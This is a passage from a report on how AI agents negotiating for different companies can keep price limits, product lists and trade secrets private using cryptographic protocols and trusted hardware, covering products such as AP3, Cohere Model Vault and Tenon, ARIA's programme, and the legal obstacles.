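The number of meetings affects both cost and leakage. If a law firm charges $2,000 to compare two price limits, and a protocol costs $60,000 to build and review, the protocol pays for itself after 30 comparisons. But 30 answers to the same counterpart could reveal far more information than a seven-bit price limit contains, so it is safest to spread the cost by using one program with many different counterparts.

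ARIA's advice to use trusted hardware for low stakes and cryptography for high stakes doesn't cover high-stakes tasks that also need heavy computation before a deadline. In those cases, the principals can keep the most valuable part of the secret out of the session or turn to a person they both trust.

### Three cases

| | Price overlap | Product lists | Undisclosed process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Garbled circuit that withstands malicious parties | PSI with a cap on list length | Sealed session, backed by a confidentiality agreement |
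| Result released | Yes or no | The number of matches, to the customer only | "No deal", a deal subject to a trial, or the process in exchange for payment |
| Remaining leak | A bound on the other side's limit | List lengths, and whether a guessed product is on the list | The refusal itself, and the whole process if the hardware fails |
| Main cost | Writing and checking the software | Agreeing on product codes and limiting repeat queries | Agreeing on the program and model, and auditing them |

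In the running example, the seller learns much more from a "yes" than the buyer does. The seller can rule out every buyer limit below 100, which leaves 28 possibilities and gives the seller about 2.2 bits of information, compared with 0.08 for the buyer. The buyer can't prevent this by keeping the answer to itself, because continuing to negotiate would reveal it.

A "yes" also leaves the price open, and if the agents then haggle over it, their offers will reveal much of what the circuit hid. Principals who have a neutral reference price, such as a published market price, can avoid this by testing that price instead. If the reference price is 110, each agent checks privately whether its principal would accept it, and the circuit reports only whether both would. This takes a single AND gate. An agent that enters "no" learns nothing about the other side. A "yes" should bind the agent to trade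 if the other side also accepts, so that it cannot enter "yes" only to learn the other side's answer.

For the product lists, suppose a customer needs 60 components and a supplier makes 400. The customer doesn't want to reveal what it is designing, and the supplier doesn't advertise some of its products. *Compact and Malicious Private Set Intersection for Small Sets* (Rosulek and Trieu) describes a protocol for lists of up to 500 items that withstands malicious parties. At publication, it needed less time and communication at this size than any other known PSI protocol, including those that assume honest-but-curious parties.

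The parties can also choose how much to reveal. OpenMined's *Private set intersection with the Paillier cryptosystem* describes versions that reveal only the number of matches, or only whether any exist. Here the customer alone should receive the count. The supplier then learns the length of the customer's list but nothing about what is on it, and the customer can name the components later if the count is high enough to justify asking for a quote.

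With a standard catalogue of 10,000 codes and a cap of 60 per session, a customer could map the supplier's whole range in 167 sessions. The supplier should therefore also limit the number of sessions each verified company can run. The supplier can lie too, as OpenMined points out, though a customer would discover a false match when it tried to order. When the lists contain existing records, such as product licences, the parties can use a protocol like Falzon and Markatou's, in which an authority approves one side's entries in advance. The matching then takes a single round of messages.

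For the undisclosed process, suppose an inventor wants $2 million for a way to make a plastic at a lower temperature. The principals need a sealed session because the buyer's agent has to read and judge laboratory notes. But the parts for a physical attack on the hardware cost less than $1,000, which is little compared with the $2 million price, so the principals should choose a host with no stake in the sale and also sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement gives the inventor a legal claim if the hardware fails. It also helps show that the inventor took reasonable steps to keep the process secret, which American and European law require for trade secrets.

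Laboratory notes may not show whether the process will work in a factory, so the session should be able to return a third result, a deal subject to a trial. The buyer puts the $2 million in escrow, the inventor runs the process on its own equipment, and the buyer's engineers measure only the plastic it produces. If the plastic meets the agreed standard, the inventor receives the money and the buyer receives the process.

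If the process were worth $200 million, the inventor would do better to apply for a patent before showing it to anyone. But patent offices normally publish an application after 18 months, so patenting does not suit an inventor who wants to keep the process secret permanently.

### When a person or a contract is better

A lawyer who hears that the seller will accept 100 and the buyer will pay 120 can confirm within a minute that a deal is possible, with no software to review. Using a human intermediary is usually the best choice for a single negotiation between parties who already trust the same person. A person is also better when the task calls for physical inspection or judgment about people, such as whether an inventor can be relied on to train the buyer's staff. Unlike a program, a law firm owes its clients professional duties, and they can sue it for breaking them.

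A confidentiality agreement works best when misuse leaves evidence. A supplier that shares a customer list can include a few invented customers and watch whether anyone contacts them. An agreement does little to protect a price limit, because nobody could prove that a seller held out for 118 because it knew the buyer would pay 120. The penalty also has to be large enough. If a buyer would gain $1 million from misusing an invention and the inventor has a 20% chance of proving it, the agreement alone deters the buyer only if it expects to owe more than $5 million in damages when misuse is proven.

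Silence Laboratories' *Privacy Preserving Agent-to-Agent Collaboration for Google's A2A Ecosystem* argues against relying on people and contracts. It says that companies spend weeks negotiating confidentiality agreements while agents can connect in seconds, and that no contract can stop a hijacked agent. Silence Laboratories sells the alternative, and its comparison leaves out the time two companies need to agree on a protocol. The argument is much stronger for thousands of small negotiations, each worth less than a lawyer's fee.

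The parties can also give an outsider a smaller role. *Two-party Private Set Intersection with an Untrusted Third Party* describes protocols in which a helper assists two parties in matching large lists. In nearly all of them, the helper may learn how many entries match. The parties have to assume that at most one of the three cheats, and one of them may still take the answer and leave before the others learn anything. A trade association could be the helper without seeing its members' lists.

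### What companies can use now

*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, launched a protected model service on 16 September 2026. The service is available at no extra charge to customers of Model Vault, which gives each customer its own copy of Cohere's models. The protected service runs on Intel or AMD processors with TEEs and Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere says every response comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the hardware is checked for every request or only at start-up. Cohere also plans to publish the code that serves the models so that auditors can confirm the code keeps no data.

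The service protects one customer from Cohere and the cloud provider, which is a different problem from protecting two negotiators from each other. The customer sends the prompts and holds the keys to the responses. If the buyer were the customer, the seller would have to trust the buyer not to ask the model for the seller's secrets. The buyer and seller would still need a session program that both had approved and that controlled its inputs and outputs.

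AP3, Silence Laboratories' extension to the Agent2Agent standard, is closer to what negotiating agents need but is at an earlier stage. The company has contributed it to a branch of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software. The plan in LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *Agent Privacy Preserving Protocol (AP3)* starts with PSI, followed by "private pricing and negotiation" in months two to four. Tools for writing custom functions and work on formally verifying the protocol come later.

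AP3's released code covers only PSI, although *Operations*, an early page of its documentation, also announced private database lookup and general MPC. PyPI's *ap3-functions*, the listing for the cryptographic package in a public software library, lists only PSI. Its example checks one customer against a sanctions list in four messages and returns a match or no match. PyPI's *Agent Privacy-Preserving Protocol*, the listing for the main package, still described other cryptographic operations as future work in December 2026. A developer could therefore use AP3 to try list matching, but would have to write a price comparison separately.

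Anyone who tries AP3 should check what the agents announce about themselves. In an example from its early documentation, an agent advertises that its list has 16 entries with three fields each, comes from the finance industry and changes daily. In the product-list case, a rival could learn from such announcements, before any matching took place, how fast the supplier's range was growing. The choice of cryptography also limits how long the secrets will stay protected. LF Decentralized Trust Labs lists resistance to quantum computers among AP3's aims, but the released PSI code uses an elliptic-curve group, which a large quantum computer could break.

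*Silence Laboratories wins Accenture Tech Next Challenge 2026* (Pande, 2026) reports that AP3 won a track of an Accenture start-up competition in August, but the prize is not evidence that anyone uses AP3. *Banks Won't Hand Their Data to Another Bank's Agent* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026) reports that the custody company BitGo uses Silence Laboratories' MPC software to protect cryptocurrency keys, not to negotiate.

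*AgentyxCrypt* is a research framework that adds a layer of protection to any agent platform. Its four levels range from unrestricted data exchange to computing entirely on encrypted data. It appears to be a version of AgentCrypt, mentioned earlier for its access checks. A supplier's agent could send its public catalogue at the lowest level and use the highest for its price limit. The researchers also built test tasks, based on privacy regulations, that cover all four levels. Running a language model on encrypted data is still slow, so the top level suits small calculations.

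Tenon, a network for AI agents that work across companies, is still only a plan, which Affinidi and Terminal 3 presented in Singapore on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Affinidi and Terminal 3 Plan Network to Govern Cross-Company AI Agents* (2026) says Tenon would check each agent's identity and authority, run sensitive work in secure enclaves and keep a permanent private log of every action. The companies gave no launch date and named no participating banks. They plan to start with overseas transfers and disputed card charges, and CNA's *2 tech firms team up to build network to make AI agents* (2026) says the aim is to handle these without exposing customers' account details.

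A payments company uses one of Affinidi's existing products to control which agents may book rides, flights and hotels, and to record what they do, according to the press release *Affinidi and CardInfoLink Put the Missing Trust Layer for AI Agents* (Asia Bulletin, 2026). The product does not compute on secret inputs, so its use provides little evidence about whether private negotiation works.

None of these developers reports a real negotiation in which AI agents for two principals used MPC, PSI or a TEE to hide their secrets from each other, though companies may have held one without announcing it. The best commercial evidence so far comes from the Danish sugar-beet market and J.P. Morgan's Prime Match, neither of which used AI agents.

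### ARIA's programme

The largest public effort described here is Scaling Trust, a British programme that ARIA is backing with nearly £50 million. It pays for open-source tools that help agents negotiate, choose security protocols and report back to their principals. It also funds basic research, including three research centres, and reviews new applications every quarter.

Some early projects have finished. In one, which Marro describes in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, two language-model agents negotiated a contract and turned it into a blockchain program that enforced the terms. This stops an agent from breaking a deal but does not hide the agents' price limits.

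ARIA will test agents in an arena, a physical site in the UK where they will run small organisations that trade with each other, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Other teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), the contract to design and build the arena is worth up to £10 million and will last up to three years. ARIA planned to open the arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to go live in early 2027.

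ARIA intends to score each agent on both completing its task and following its security policy, so an agent that closes every deal by revealing its price limit would score badly. One challenge under consideration would give agents points for finding what their private data have in common and deduct points if any agent learns more than that. The winning strategy is essentially PSI, but the instructions would not mention it, so the challenge would test whether an agent can recognise that it needs a protocol. The models in Bottazzi and Park's experiment did not have to do this.

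### Obstacles to adoption

Even with good tools, the principals have to agree on the code and the model. If twenty companies all traded with each other and each pair wrote its own session program, there would be 190 programs to review. A shared program would need only one public audit and a check by each company. This favours open standards. Jay Prakash, the head of Silence Laboratories, told Bizouati-Kennedy that no institution would send its most sensitive work through a protocol that a single company controlled. However, one bug in a shared program exposes everyone who uses it.

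Updates also cause problems, because every new version has a new hash, and a principal that accepts only the approved hash will reject an urgent security fix. Before negotiations start, the principals should agree on who may approve a fix and how quickly. When a fix is released, they should suspend negotiations until both have accepted it.

Few companies have the necessary skills. ARIA says that a private data-sharing arrangement currently requires custom legal agreements and specialist cryptographic tools, which a large drug company can afford but a clinic cannot. It hopes that agents will eventually set up such arrangements in seconds. Its approaches range from agents that choose from a list of approved protocols to agents that design new ones. Choosing from the approved list is much safer for now, because a principal without a cryptographer could not tell whether a new design was sound.

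PyPI does not audit the packages it distributes, and its listing for AP3 has no signed record of how the developers built the files. A company that wants to protect real secrets should therefore build AP3 from source code it has reviewed.

Many companies will be tempted to go without these protocols. Prakash told Bizouati-Kennedy that AP3's main competitor is the habit of pasting sensitive data into prompts, which works today but leaks data without anyone noticing. Prakash has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point applies to every protocol described here, because companies can see the expense and effort from the start but usually can't see the leaks a protocol prevents.

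Liability after a breach is unsettled. Suppose the inventor's process appears in the buyer's factory a year after the buyer's agent refused it. The leak could have come from the chip, the host, the session program or the model's output, or the buyer's engineers might have discovered the process independently. Chip makers do not promise protection against physical attacks, and the session has erased the conversation. Bizouati-Kennedy reports that lawyers have not resolved who is liable when an autonomous process goes wrong, and that AP3 leaves liability, identity and authority of agents to other systems.

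The principals should therefore settle liability in an ordinary contract before the session. For each component, the contract should specify who pays if it fails and up to what amount. It should also list the records each side must keep, such as the attestations and the hashes of the inputs. A permanent log like the one planned for Tenon would help with evidence, provided it left out the text of the conversation.

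Competition law applies however the parties communicate. In the United States and the European Union, competitors can break the law by exchanging their planned prices, even through an intermediary. Encryption limits what they learn, but sharing even the result that the protocol reveals can be illegal. If two rival suppliers used MPC to check whether both would charge at least 110, a "yes" would help them fix prices. A buyer and a seller who compare price limits for their own sale rarely have this problem, but a supplier and a customer that also compete with each other might have it, because a list of shared products could show each where the other plans to expand.

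Companies planning a merger often handle this risk with a clean team, a group of outside lawyers and consultants who see both sides' data and pass on only approved summaries. A sealed session could serve a similar purpose, but regulators have more experience judging clean teams, and a clean team's members can testify. Competitors who want to use a protocol should have a competition lawyer approve the exact question and every possible answer before anyone writes the code.
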